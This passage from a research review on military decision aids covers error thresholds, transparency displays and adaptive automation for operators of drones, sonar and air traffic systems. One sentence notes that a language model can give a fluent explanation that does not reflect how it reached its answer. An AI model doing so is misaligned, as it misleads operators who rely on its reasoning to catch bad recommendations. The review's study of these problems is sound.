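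People with higher spatial ability found more enemies with either aid and preferred the vibrating belt, while those with lower spatial ability preferred the icons. That preference may have hurt their performance, because watching icons takes the eyes off the scene. In an earlier experiment with a perfectly reliable aid, *Individual Differences In Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) found that people with lower spatial ability did the robot tasks as well as everyone else once the aid was helping with the gunnery.

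### RoboLeader with errors

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, studied the same two kinds of error in RoboLeader, the agent that reroutes a team of robots. Operators managed four robots with a RoboLeader that tended either to recommend unnecessary changes or to miss necessary ones. It was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Operators also had to answer radio messages and watch gauges, and in some missions friendly soldiers made the scene more crowded.

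The type of error affected the tasks that required searching the screen, namely finding targets, editing routes and maintaining situation awareness. People with higher spatial ability were better at editing routes and, as in the first RoboLeader experiment, at finding targets. Spatial ability therefore helps predict who will be better at finding targets, but designers can't use it to decide where to set the threshold.

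Attention control affected performance on the radio and gauges more than on the main tasks. An operator with weak attention control may keep finding targets with a faulty aid but overlook a fuel warning, so an evaluation that counts only targets could make the aid look harmless. This result also supports personal thresholds less than the gunner experiment does, because we can't tell from an operator's slow radio responses whether false alarms or misses would hurt them more.

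### Are aids below 70% worse than none?

Designers often hear that an aid less than about 70% or 75% reliable does more harm than good. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim. If it were true for every operator, there would be little point in working out a break-even reliability for each one.

The figure comes from Wickens and Dixon, who combined 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid. They scored each comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 otherwise, with a few scored 2 or −2. They then fitted a straight line relating those scores to the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

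Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, redid the analysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They dropped studies that lacked a proper comparison with unaided work, added newer ones and measured the size of each effect, not just its significance. Their line, based on 34 comparisons from 12 studies, crossed zero at 65%, close to the original figure, but the confidence interval was much wider, from 39% to 72%.

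Despite the apparent agreement, there is little evidence about poor aids. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar flight simulations. Those two studies also supplied every comparison in which the aid was less than 65% reliable. Another study found a large benefit from an aid that was right 67% of the time, but the task was a simple visual search. The crossing point may therefore reflect the difference between busy cockpits and simple searches as much as the difference between good and bad aids.

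The kind of error also mattered when reliability was the same. In the 2007 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, one of the two flight studies, an aid that was right 60% of the time and tended to give false alarms lowered performance on both measures by more than two standard deviations. An equally reliable aid that tended to miss events lowered one measure by one standard deviation and appeared to improve the other slightly. A rule based only on reliability would rate both aids as equally bad.

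Reliability is a particularly poor guide when targets are rare. In the example with 1,000 images, the detector is right 90% of the time at the low threshold and almost 98% at the high one. A detector that never marked anything would be right 98% of the time and would find no launchers. One that marked 420 images, including all 20 launchers, would be only 60% reliable, but a patient analyst could safely skip the other 580.

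Rein and colleagues ran into this problem when they assessed Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers about aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. It scored well above the 65% standard when they gave it credit for not alerting on a large number of aircraft pairs that were in no danger, but failed when they did not. They suggest also looking at the share of alerts that are correct, which means more to a controller, but the studies did not show how high that share needs to be.

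Zhang and colleagues' own experiment does not settle the matter either. In the first part, 36 students sorted shapes into two categories, sometimes with advice that was right 82% or 50% of the time. They were slower with the 50% advice than with none, and no faster with the 82% advice. But with only two possible answers, advice that is right half the time is no better than guessing, and neither aid's accuracy was close to 70%.

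The 70% rule is best treated as a warning to compare crews' performance with and without an unreliable aid before fielding it. The test should use the crew's real tasks and a realistic share of targets, and count misses and false alarms separately.

### One threshold or several

The gunner experiment's unadjusted results seem to support setting a threshold that gives more false alarms to operators who find it hard to divide their attention, but not one that gives fewer to everyone else. With the false-alarm-prone aid, students with lower attention control found 23 percentage points more enemies, while those with higher attention control found only two points fewer. A service that cared only about finding enemies could give that aid to everybody and find almost as many as it would with personal thresholds. Personal thresholds become worthwhile if the adjusted results are right, but 24 students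 are too few to tell which results to trust.

The experiment also compared two extremes, an aid that misses nothing and one that misses 80% of enemies. Few designers would limit themselves to those options, and the best setting for most people may lie between them. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit warnings about nearby aircraft, found that an aid with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on another task, and that misses appeared to be harmful. In the satellite example, the high threshold produces about five false alarms for every miss and the low threshold produces 98. So although the cockpit result supports accepting some false alarms, it is a better argument for something like the high threshold.

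Setting the threshold by role is easier to justify, because people in some roles have more time to check alerts than others. An analyst at a desk could work with the low threshold and pass on only confirmed launchers to the people who order strikes. If the analyst confirmed 90% of the real launchers and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false alarms, they would receive reports of about 17 real launchers and 10 false ones. That is more real launchers and fewer false ones than the high threshold would give them. But checking 117 alerts at 30 seconds each would take one analyst almost an hour, and commanders would be tempted to skip that step in a campaign that strikes a target every minute and a half.

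Air traffic control shows another drawback of dividing alerts by role. When Rein and colleagues wrote, American controllers often worked in pairs. Conflict Probe could warn 20 minutes ahead, but its warnings appeared only on the planning controller's screen. The radar controller had a separate alert that gave two or three minutes' notice. Controllers generally thought Conflict Probe gave too many false alerts, and the FAA was concerned that adding its warnings to the radar screen would be distracting. But without the warnings, the radar controller knew less about what was coming and could not help the other controller plan. A controller working alone at a busy time would hardly look at the planning screen.

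Personal thresholds would create the same problem between people in the same role. In the satellite example, one analyst would see about 81 marks that the other did not. If the first analyst mentions the vehicle at the crossroads and the second has no mark there, the second may think the software rated it harmless, although its score is the same on both screens. The confusion could be worse at a shift change, when an operator takes over a map that suddenly looks emptier. A rested sonar operator would likewise inherit a setting suited to a tired one at the end of a watch.

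An operator who receives many doubtful alerts through one channel may start to discount good alerts from another on the same screen. *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) found a similar effect among participants monitoring two drones, who trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable.

Operators could keep a common picture by sharing one threshold for what appears on the map and having personal thresholds for what interrupts them. Everyone would see the same marks and scores, but a mark that sounds an alarm for one operator might appear silently for another. The commander would set the shared threshold, because how to weigh a missed launcher against a false alarm depends on the mission, not on an operator's attention span. Operators might still take a silent mark to mean that there is no danger.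 A service could test for this by giving two operators different alarm settings, asking each which areas are clear, and counting how often they disagree.

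## Deciding how much the aid should explain

A bare alert or recommendation gives the operator the aid's conclusion but little help in judging it. An aid can also show its plan, its reasons, its confidence and the results it expects. The National Academies committee expected human-AI teams to outperform people or machines working alone only if, among other things, the people could understand and predict the AI. Explanations are meant to help operators do this, but they take time to read, and operators differ in how much explanation they can use.

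### One recommendation at three levels

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a three-level model that many designers now use. The levels correspond to the three parts of situation awareness. In the invented example below, an aid chooses which of two drones should search a bridge.

| Level | What the aid shows | Example |
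|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, its goal and the action it proposes | Send Drone 2 to search the bridge. Drone 1 is the alternative. |
| 2 | Its reasons and the limits it considered | Speed and staying hidden count for 45% each, and fuel for 10%. Drone 2 is faster and uses less fuel. Drone 1 is harder to spot. |
| 3 | The results it expects and how uncertain they are | Drone 2 should arrive in 12 to 16 minutes and use 25 litres of fuel. It will probably succeed, but the weather report is two hours old. |

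The three levels are different kinds of information, and an operator does not always need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected result, without level 2.

They also stress that the aim is to calibrate trust better, which does not always mean increasing it. An operator who learns that the weather report is two hours old has good reason to trust the arrival time less.

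Uncertainty is the hardest part to show. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although it cuts failures from five in 100 to one. People also take more risks when they see the same odds presented as a chance of loss. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend ranges or graphics over single probabilities, and advise military designers to show the chance of success rather than failure. They admit that the research on this is unclear. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a more recent experiment on collision problems, in which showing confidence estimates beside the aid's recommendations brought no benefit.

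### Testing the levels

The main test of the model is an experiment by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students managed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a simulated agent recommended a first and a second plan, and the student decided which to carry out. Each student completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. The display used text, changes to the vehicle icons on the map and a pie chart.

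With all three levels, students performed best and were best at accepting the agent's recommendation when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload. Their trust in the agent rose with each level.

The third setting added expected results and uncertainty together, so the experiment could not show which of them helped. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) separated the two in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, using a similar base-defense task. Participants again did best with everything on the screen, including uncertainty, and again reported no extra workload. But this time they took longer to decide when they had more to read.

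Other tests of the model found that extra detail could be useless or harmful. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several of them. In one, participants watched for threats while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. They understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included its predictions, but also showing how uncertain the robot's information was did not improve their understanding.

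In another study, participants guided a convoy with RoboLeader, the simulated agent from the earlier experiments, which now recommended route changes. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, participants chose better routes and accepted fewer suggestions uncritically than when it gave no reason. The benefit disappeared when RoboLeader also showed how old the information was, for example one hour. An hour-old fog report is hard to interpret because the fog may have cleared or thickened since.

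A second convoy experiment gave participants information about both routes, so they could compare the routes themselves. The aid's reasons now helped little, and they seemed to harm people who had described themselves as prone to relying on automation without checking it. Those who considered themselves less prone to this coped better. This is some evidence that the right amount of explanation depends on the person, although it rests on a questionnaire and one ambiguous piece of information.

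In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, fuller displays helped on average, but eight missions per display were too few to show reliably which individuals benefited.

### Attention control and the benefit of explanations

In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) at the University of Western Australia tested directly whether the benefit depends on ability. Participants chose which uninhabited vehicles to send on simulated missions, with advice from an automated aid that had no, medium or high transparency. The researchers compared the effect of transparency on people with higher and lower attention control. They measured the accuracy of automation use, meaning accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

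More transparency made people with higher attention control more accurate but did not benefit those with lower attention control. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that this could matter for designing displays and for selecting and training operators.

An earlier experiment by the same group illustrates what such displays contain. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), participants had up to 60 seconds to choose between two vehicles. The vehicles differed in speed, fuel use and how easily an outsider could spot them, and the importance of each measure changed from mission to mission. Bad weather and other conditions could alter the scores. The medium display showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each measure and the aid's final scores. The high display also showed which conditions the aid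 had taken into account and how much each had changed the score.

The 193 participants in that experiment used an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. They also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate, so they could not get full credit for a lucky choice. Those with the high display were more accurate, decided faster and reported less workload. People normally reject more good advice from an unreliable aid, and the high display eliminated that effect. But it did not stop people from accepting bad advice from the more reliable aid. Fuller explanations may therefore reduce algorithm aversion more than automation bias, which is the more dangerous of the two when the aid recommends a strike.

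Gegoff and colleagues (2025) found that people with lower attention control did not benefit from more information, but not that less information would help them. Everyone can therefore have the same detailed display, rather than a personal one, unless the extra detail slows these people down, distracts them from other work or makes their decisions worse.

### Why an explanation can be hard to use

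Lower numbers are better on all three measures. The difference is probably because operators have to read and check an explanation. In the bridge example, suppose a new storm will add ten minutes to Drone 2's journey. The storm appears on the operator's map, but the aid has left it out.

| | Weight | Drone 1 | Drone 2, according to the aid | Drone 2, with the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to arrive | 45% | 20 | 14 | 24 |
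| Ease of being spotted | 45% | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Litres of fuel | 10% | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| Total weight of measures on which Drone 2 is better | | | 55% | 10% |

By the aid's figures, Drone 2 is better on measures that carry 55% of the weight. With the storm included, Drone 2 is better only on fuel, so the operator should send Drone 1.

An operator who sees only the recommendation would have to compare the drones from scratch to find the mistake. A display that lists the conditions behind each score makes the mistake easier to find, because the storm is missing from the list. But the operator still has to notice the omission, check that the storm lies on Drone 2's route, add ten minutes, compare 24 with 20 and go back to the weights. Someone who loses their place when the radio interrupts may run out of time and accept the recommendation. Attention control should help with this kind of checking,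 but people who score well on it often have better working memory too, so the 2025 result does not isolate the cause.

Research on time pressure supports this account to some extent. Tatasciore and Loft studied this question in a vehicle task in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) review such research in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* and conclude that more transparency does not seem to make up for the accuracy people lose under high time pressure or when they have other tasks. Explanations may therefore be least useful when crews are most likely to need them.

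More detail takes longer to read, but the fuller display in the 2023 experiment still made people faster. It did some of the arithmetic for them, which may have saved more time than the extra reading took. People may also speed up because a detailed explanation looks convincing and they stop checking the advice. Average decision time doesn't show which of these happened, so testers also need to count how often people accept bad advice.

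Showing the information without a recommendation may not help either. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that additional information improved performance only when it came with a recommendation.

The Australian displays showed the aid's actual calculation, so a missing storm was a real sign of a mistake. A newer aid may not do this. A language model can write a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. An operator who checks that explanation carefully may find nothing wrong with it and still accept a bad recommendation.

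### A redesign that reduced use

Another approach is to change the screen so that operators with weaker memory or attention find it easier to use. Saqer (2015), in *Mitigating Effects of Working Memory Constraints on Automation Use through Interface Redesign*, tried this with a simulated air defence task. In the first of two studies, participants took tests of working memory, simple memory span and controlled attention. They then defended against attacks under different levels of workload and automation while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

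People with better scores did better at the main task, but the scores did not predict how much they used the automation. The only measure that did was how often they looked at the panel where its messages appeared. The earlier paper by Saqer and Parasuraman, by contrast, linked working memory to effective use of the automation. The findings may differ partly because using an aid often is not the same as using it effectively.

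Saqer then added a chime and a flicker to draw participants' eyes to the message panel. They did not look at the panel more, and they used the automation less. Saqer's summary of the results reports no narrowing of the gap between operators. Short-term memory unexpectedly predicted performance on the main task.

One possible reason is that the chime and flicker added two more interruptions to an already busy task. The first study also found only a correlation between looking at the panel and using the automation. People may have looked at the panel because they had already decided to use the automation, in which case drawing their eyes to it would not change much. The redesign was meant to help people notice messages, not understand them, so its failure is not evidence against clearer explanations. It does show that a change that seems sensible from eye-tracking data can have the opposite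 of its intended effect, so designers should test such changes before giving them to crews.

### Choosing what to put on the screen

**Less text** is the simplest option, and the convoy experiment supports removing details that operators can't interpret. An aid could replace the age of a fog report with a wider range of arrival times. Bhaskara, reviewing the research for Australia's defence science agency, notes that the highest level of transparency did not always give the best results. But cutting the reasons altogether would take away information that people with higher attention control use well. In the bridge example, it would also remove the clue that the aid had missed the storm.

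**Layered detail** keeps the reasons but puts the most urgent information first. The screen could show the recommended drone and its arrival time in large type, with the weights and conditions below. This would suit an operator who has ten seconds for one decision and a minute for the next. The lower layer should stay visible. Chen and colleagues warn against relying on drop-down menus because remembering the figures after a menu closes adds to the load on working memory. Layering is a reasonable design idea, but none of the experiments above tested whether it helps people with lower attention control.

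Tatasciore and colleagues directly tested **explanation on request** by letting participants choose a simple or detailed display for each mission, with an aid that was right 80% of the time. In the first of their two experiments, 73 students each did 150 missions. Across both experiments, participants chose the detailed display 41% of the time. They chose it more often for missions they thought were difficult, but not for those where a mistake would cost them more money. Having the choice made them no more accurate than always having either display.

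In these two experiments, the detailed display did not improve accuracy even when everyone had it, so there was little benefit that letting operators choose whether to see it could preserve or increase. But when the team pooled all its work with this task, more transparency improved accuracy, made people faster and reduced workload. Explanation on request may still be worthwhile where screen space is short, but an operator has to suspect a problem before asking. A mission with an overlooked storm may look easy, and the people who most need to check may be the least likely to realise they should.

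**A redesign for everyone** is meant to make the explanation easier to understand without removing information. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed map on which a larger icon means a vehicle can arrive sooner, and a more solid one means its equipment suits the mission better. An operator could then see why the aid had not ranked the nearest vehicle first. They also cite an experiment in which colours showed how reliable each source of information was. When the task became more demanding, performance fell less for participants who had the colours.

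Graphics can also be too complex. Chen and colleagues describe an icon that combined five kinds of evidence about risk and trust. It had so many possible combinations that users would struggle to remember them, and some looked almost identical. Replacing a paragraph with an icon like that would only change what the operator has to remember.

For most crews, the best starting point is to redesign the aid for everyone, with layered detail. This preserves the information that helped people with higher attention control and avoids sorting thousands of users by a test score. For the bridge mission, the aid could show the recommended drone, its likely arrival time and the conditions it had taken into account on the same map as the current weather. The operator could then see the storm the aid had missed without comparing two panels.

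A service should test that display against a simpler one while operators also answer the radio and work to realistic deadlines. It should count how often operators accept bad advice separately from how often they reject good advice, and compare the results for people with higher and lower attention control. If those with lower attention control make better decisions with the simpler display, that would support giving them a different version, which the existing experiments do not.

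## Adapting the aid during a mission

A test before a mission measures operators on one day, usually when they are rested. Hours later, the same person may be exhausted, bored or answering two radios at once, and settings that suited them at the start may give too little help or help with the wrong task. Designers therefore use adaptive automation, in which the aid does more or less during the mission.

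### What changes over a long shift

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The personnel searched sonar images after the researchers had added a few artificial targets. An aid drew a dashed circle around anything that might be the main type of target, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. Like the systems in service, the aid missed some targets and circled some harmless objects.

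Each person stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. They worked without the aid in one of the first two sessions and with it in the other three.

| Average result with the aid | Rested | 12:30 a.m. | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Trust in the aid (1 to 7) | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
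| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Minutes taken | 103 | 84 | 73 |

Tired operators found as many targets as rested ones and finished half an hour sooner. But they became more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in correct finds stayed about the same. These confidence ratings help determine what the navy sends to confirm or destroy a reported object. Software that tracked only the number of targets found would not have intervened.

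Performance held up overnight, but the experiment can't show whether the aid was the reason, because nobody worked without it at night. During the day, operators found 78.7% of targets without the aid, almost the same as with it. In earlier work, the same researchers found that performance held up overnight without an aid, and they think training and practice are a more likely explanation.

The fall in trust is just as hard to interpret, because by the last session operators were more tired and had also seen more of the aid's mistakes. Smith and colleagues favour fatigue as the explanation, partly because operators' ratings of how familiar they were with the aid did not change. A comparison with a rested group that had the same amount of practice would have been a better check.

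Boredom can also wear people down on long missions. Researchers from the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours, with deliberately little to do. An aid recommended answers when the students counted green diamonds on a picture and when they checked that tanks marked for attack were enemy tanks, which looked only slightly different from friendly ones. The aid was right 87% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the rest.

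With the less reliable aid, accuracy on the tanks stayed steady for about 45 minutes, fell during the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, so the recovery probably came from renewed effort. With the more reliable aid, accuracy declined less and students maintained their performance on the counting task better.

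Students followed the aid's advice about tanks less as time went on, although the researchers had expected tired students to rely on it more. They may have come to see checking the aid as an extra task they could drop. Personality tests taken beforehand did not predict performance. Students who reported more distress left more pictures unexamined, but they reported it after the mission, so doing badly may have caused the distress.

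### Worse than other people or worse than usual

If an operator is more tired than their colleagues, a commander can choose someone else or change the aid's settings before the mission. Adaptive automation has to detect when an operator is more tired than usual.

In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, 204 students had to step in when automation missed a conflict between aircraft. Every three minutes the simulation paused, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared each student's average with everyone else's, and each student's ratings shortly before a failure with that student's own average. The table shows how the odds of fixing a missed conflict changed with each extra point on a rating.

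| One point higher | Than other students | Than the student's own average |
|---|---|---|
| Workload | No clear effect | Divided by 1.75 |
| Fatigue | Divided by 1.13 | Divided by 1.40 |
| Trust | No clear effect | Multiplied by 1.36 |

Suppose a student normally fixes 80% of missed conflicts, or odds of 4 to 1. If the student rates workload two points above their own average, the odds are divided by 1.75 for each point, giving 4 / (1.75 × 1.75), or about 1.3 to 1, a 57% chance. Another student who always gives that higher rating would not necessarily do worse, because people use rating scales differently and some cope well with a heavy load.

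About 63% of the variation in whether students fixed a conflict, and 85% of the variation in how fast they fixed it, was within individual students rather than between them. Some of this variation came from luck and from how hard each conflict was to spot, not from changes in the students' state, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on what monitoring an operator could predict.

A bigger problem is that the results did not match those of the same team's 2022 experiment. In 2022, students using automatic conflict resolution responded more slowly when their trust rose above its usual level, and those who were generally less tired responded faster as they grew more tired. Workload made no difference. In 2025, with the same kind of automation, neither the trust nor the fatigue effect reappeared, and extra workload made students miss more conflicts. A designer who had built a trigger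 on the 2022 results would have been adapting the aid to patterns that did not replicate.

### The adaptive loop

Adaptive automation repeats five steps:

1. The software measures something about the operator or the mission, such as how quickly the operator answers the radio.
2. It compares the measurement with a threshold.
3. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the aid takes on more work or hands some back.
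4. The display tells the operator what has changed.
5. When conditions improve, the aid returns to its earlier setting.

*The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes test software that adapts its help to the operator's performance. The operator watches warning lights, tunes radios, tracks a moving target with a joystick and keeps fuel tanks level. The software scores each task continuously. When a score falls too low, the software can flash a light to suggest that the operator switch on automation for that task. It can also take over the task and lock the automation switch until a set time has passed or performance has stabilised.

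It is hard to tell when to return fuel management to the operator. Once the aid is managing the fuel, the fuel score measures the aid's performance, not the operator's. The designer has to either return the task after a set time or judge from the operator's performance on other tasks whether they are ready to take it back.

### What should set it off

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) lists triggers for adapting the aid based on events, the operator's performance, the operator's physiology, models that predict workload, or combinations of these. Operators can also switch on the aid themselves, which researchers usually call adaptable automation.

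| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | An attack begins and the aircraft turns on all its defences | Designers can match it to planned tactics | It takes no account of how the operator is coping |
| Performance | Radio replies become slow and the aid takes over route planning | It measures something the mission needs | Performance has to get worse first |
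| Physiology | Heart rate or pupil size changes and the aid holds back routine messages | It may give an early warning | The same change can have several causes |
| Operator's choice | The operator presses a switch | The change does not come as a surprise | A busy or tired person may not realise they need help |

Changing the aid in response to the operator's performance is difficult in a real mission because the software often has no correct answer to score the operator against. If it could identify the threats the operator had missed, it could point them out. Performance triggers therefore suit tasks with a known correct response, such as answering a call sign or checking practice images planted among the real ones. Performance on these tasks is indirect evidence of how well someone is finding threats.

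An aid can adapt to physiological signals even when the correct answer to the operator's task is unknown. *One size does not fit all* describes software that estimates workload from such signals in windows as short as 12 seconds. But Vogl (2026), in *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation*, points out that the same signals may reflect workload, stress, fatigue, surprise or a faulty sensor. The aid would need to respond differently to a loose electrode than to a frightened pilot.

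The review *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* describes a discouraging simulator test with 14 experienced F-16 pilots. The pilots reported more mental effort as the mission went on, but measures of brain activity, heart rate and skin response explained only 2.2% of the variation in their reported workload. The researchers attributed this partly to large differences between pilots and modest differences between the test conditions.

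Differences between pilots are the main argument for personal baselines. *Real-time neurophysiological and subjective indices of cognitive engagement in high-speed flight* (D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues, 2024) found that objective measures were consistent within each person but varied substantially between people. But some measures may not need a personal baseline. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (Fortune, Adams and Heard, 2025) reports that its method of estimating the workload that speaking imposes worked across individuals and different kinds of human-machine team.

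Leaving the choice to operators avoids these measurement problems but relies on their judgement when it may be at its worst. The sea-floor searchers became more confident in their false alarms as they tired, so tired operators may not know when to ask for help. A prompt that the operator can accept or refuse is a reasonable compromise when there is time to answer it.

### The 2009 drone experiments

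Parasuraman and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 16 young adults. In five-minute missions, participants identified targets seen by a drone, dealt with a ground robot when it stopped, and listened for their own call sign. They also pressed a key whenever an icon moved on the map, which happened eight times per mission.

The first experiment had no automation and tested whether noticing moved icons was a good measure of how well people were keeping up. Participants noticed 35% of the moves that happened while they were working on the drone's targets, but only 13% of those that happened when the robot had stopped and its status bar was flashing. When the number of drone targets doubled from 10 to 20, the share of moves noticed during target work fell from 42% to 28%. The measure therefore varied with the demands of the task, although people missed most moves even in easy conditions.

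In the main experiment, each participant did 12 missions under three arrangements. Some missions had no aid. In others, software began identifying the drone's targets for the participant halfway through. In the adaptive missions, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than two of the first four icon moves. Once on, the aid stayed on until the end. The first two rows below cover the second half of the mission.

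| Average result | No aid | Aid always came on | Aid depended on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon moves noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Situation awareness questions correct | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both aided arrangements were better than no aid on all three measures. The adaptive arrangement was also better than the fixed one on icon moves and workload, but their difference in situation awareness could easily be due to chance. Participants also answered more of their call signs with the adaptive arrangement.

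These results support adapting to the individual less strongly than they seem to, because the aid came on in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions. It stayed off for three people in the first easier mission and for one in the second, and came on for everybody in the harder missions. Participants therefore had almost the same help, at the same moment, as when the aid came on automatically. The statistical results were also the same when the researchers left out the people for whom it had stayed off.

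Parasuraman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the trigger's sensitivity to differences between and within people. But the trigger fired 94% of the time, so it hardly distinguished one person or moment from another, and something else must explain most of the advantage. Chance is one possible explanation, since there were only 16 participants. The experiment is good evidence that a target-recognition aid can free attention for other tasks, but weak evidence for giving the aid only to those who need it.

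The researchers also report that 13 people who received the aid caught up with the three who did not need it. They would have caught up somewhat even without the aid, because four icon moves are too few to measure anyone well. A person who notices half of all moves in the long run would notice fewer than two out of four in 31% of missions (5/16). People who score badly through bad luck tend to do better on the next four moves.

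### A shared threshold or a personal one

Suppose a unit measures how long its operators take to answer the radio. Reyes usually answers in 2.0 seconds and Lind in 3.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds when they are coping well. The shared threshold is 4.0 seconds, while each personal threshold is two standard deviations above the operator's usual time.

| | Reyes | Lind |
|---|---|---|
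| Usual reply time | 2.0 s | 3.6 s |
| Personal threshold | 2.8 s | 4.4 s |
| Reply time six hours into the mission | 3.2 s | 4.1 s |
| Aid with the shared threshold of 4.0 s | Off | On |
| Aid with the personal threshold | On | Off |

The aid would help Lind under the shared threshold and Reyes under the personal one. Reyes has slowed by 60%, but began so fast that the replies still don't cross the shared threshold. Lind has slowed only a little more than on an ordinary day, but does cross it. If reply times follow a bell curve, about 16% of Lind's replies would cross the shared threshold even when nothing had changed, compared with about 2% for the personal threshold.

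An aid can compare an operator's performance with that person's own baseline or with a threshold shared by all operators. A personal baseline reveals a change that may be an early sign of trouble, even if the operator still meets the mission's requirements. If the mission requires an answer within four seconds, an operator who normally takes longer isn't doing the job, and only a shared threshold would reveal this. A service could use the shared threshold to enforce a minimum standard and the personal one to prompt a check on the operator.

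Someone also has to decide when to record the baseline. If Reyes's baseline were recorded at the end of a night shift and showed a usual time of 2.9 seconds, the personal threshold would be 3.7 seconds, and the aid would stay off when Reyes took 3.2 seconds. The unit would need to record baselines in several sessions when operators are rested, and record new ones after the task or display changes.

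### How adaptation goes wrong

An aid can switch on and off repeatedly because its help changes the measurement that triggers it. When Lind's replies reach 4.5 seconds, the aid takes over route planning. With less to do, Lind answers in 4.2 seconds, so the aid hands the routes back and the replies slow down again. Separate thresholds, such as on at 4.4 seconds and off at 3.8, would prevent this cycle, as would a minimum time between changes. Vogl cites an experiment in which heart-rate triggers moved tasks between person and machine more often than performance triggers did, with benefits that differed between tasks. The number of switches does not show which trigger is better, because a system that rarely switches may be missing chances to help.

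Making a trigger steadier usually makes it slower. If the software averages four of Lind's replies, the standard deviation of that average is half as large, at 0.2 seconds, and false triggers become much rarer. But if calls come every five minutes, collecting four replies takes at least 15 minutes. The 2009 trigger waited until half the mission was over. The sea-floor searchers had only five main targets to find in a session of over an hour, so a trigger based on missed targets could have fired long after their performance declined.

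Even well-timed help can be dangerous if it surprises the operator. An operator who looks back at a drone and finds it on a new route must work out whether the aid, a colleague or a fault changed it. A literature review from USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, stresses keeping pilots aware of the situation during handovers and informed about what the automation is doing and will do next. Forced handovers may make this harder. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators understood the situation better when handovers were voluntary.

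Skills can fade too, and a personal trigger could make this worse for the operators who need practice most. If the aid takes over map reading whenever someone struggles, the weakest map readers will practice it least. The experiments described here lasted no more than about a day, so they could not measure this loss. A service could limit how long the aid keeps a task and return it to the operator during quiet periods, which might also relieve boredom. This practice would have to come before the skill became essential, because it would be hard to relearn during a sudden failure.

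### How far military tests support personal adaptation

The newest tests with military operators cover only parts of the loop. The sea-floor study tracked trained personnel through a night but never changed the aid in response to their condition. In the study of Army aviators, a workload model controlled the aid, but the study compared ways of handing over and displaying the automation. It did not compare personal thresholds with a shared one.

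*Measuring aviator workload using EEG* comes closer to the personal baseline. Researchers first had eight Army aviators fly a simulator to find the level of demand that overloaded each one, then brought them back for flights with workload set to suit the individual. The aviators' workload ratings and some brain signals differed between the easier and harder flights. The method is useful for finding personal limits, but the researchers did not use the signals to switch an aid on. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* describes a simulation for testing how to shift tasks between people and machines. The only results so far are from a pilot study.

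Vogl (2026) proposes a higher standard of evidence, under which designers would show separately that the measurements are sound, that they predict a real hazard, and that the planned change would help. For instance, software might correctly detect that a pilot is working hard when the pilot is coping well and an interruption would only add to the load. Vogl therefore treats leaving the operator alone as a legitimate decision. Nobody has yet shown that this framework improves results.

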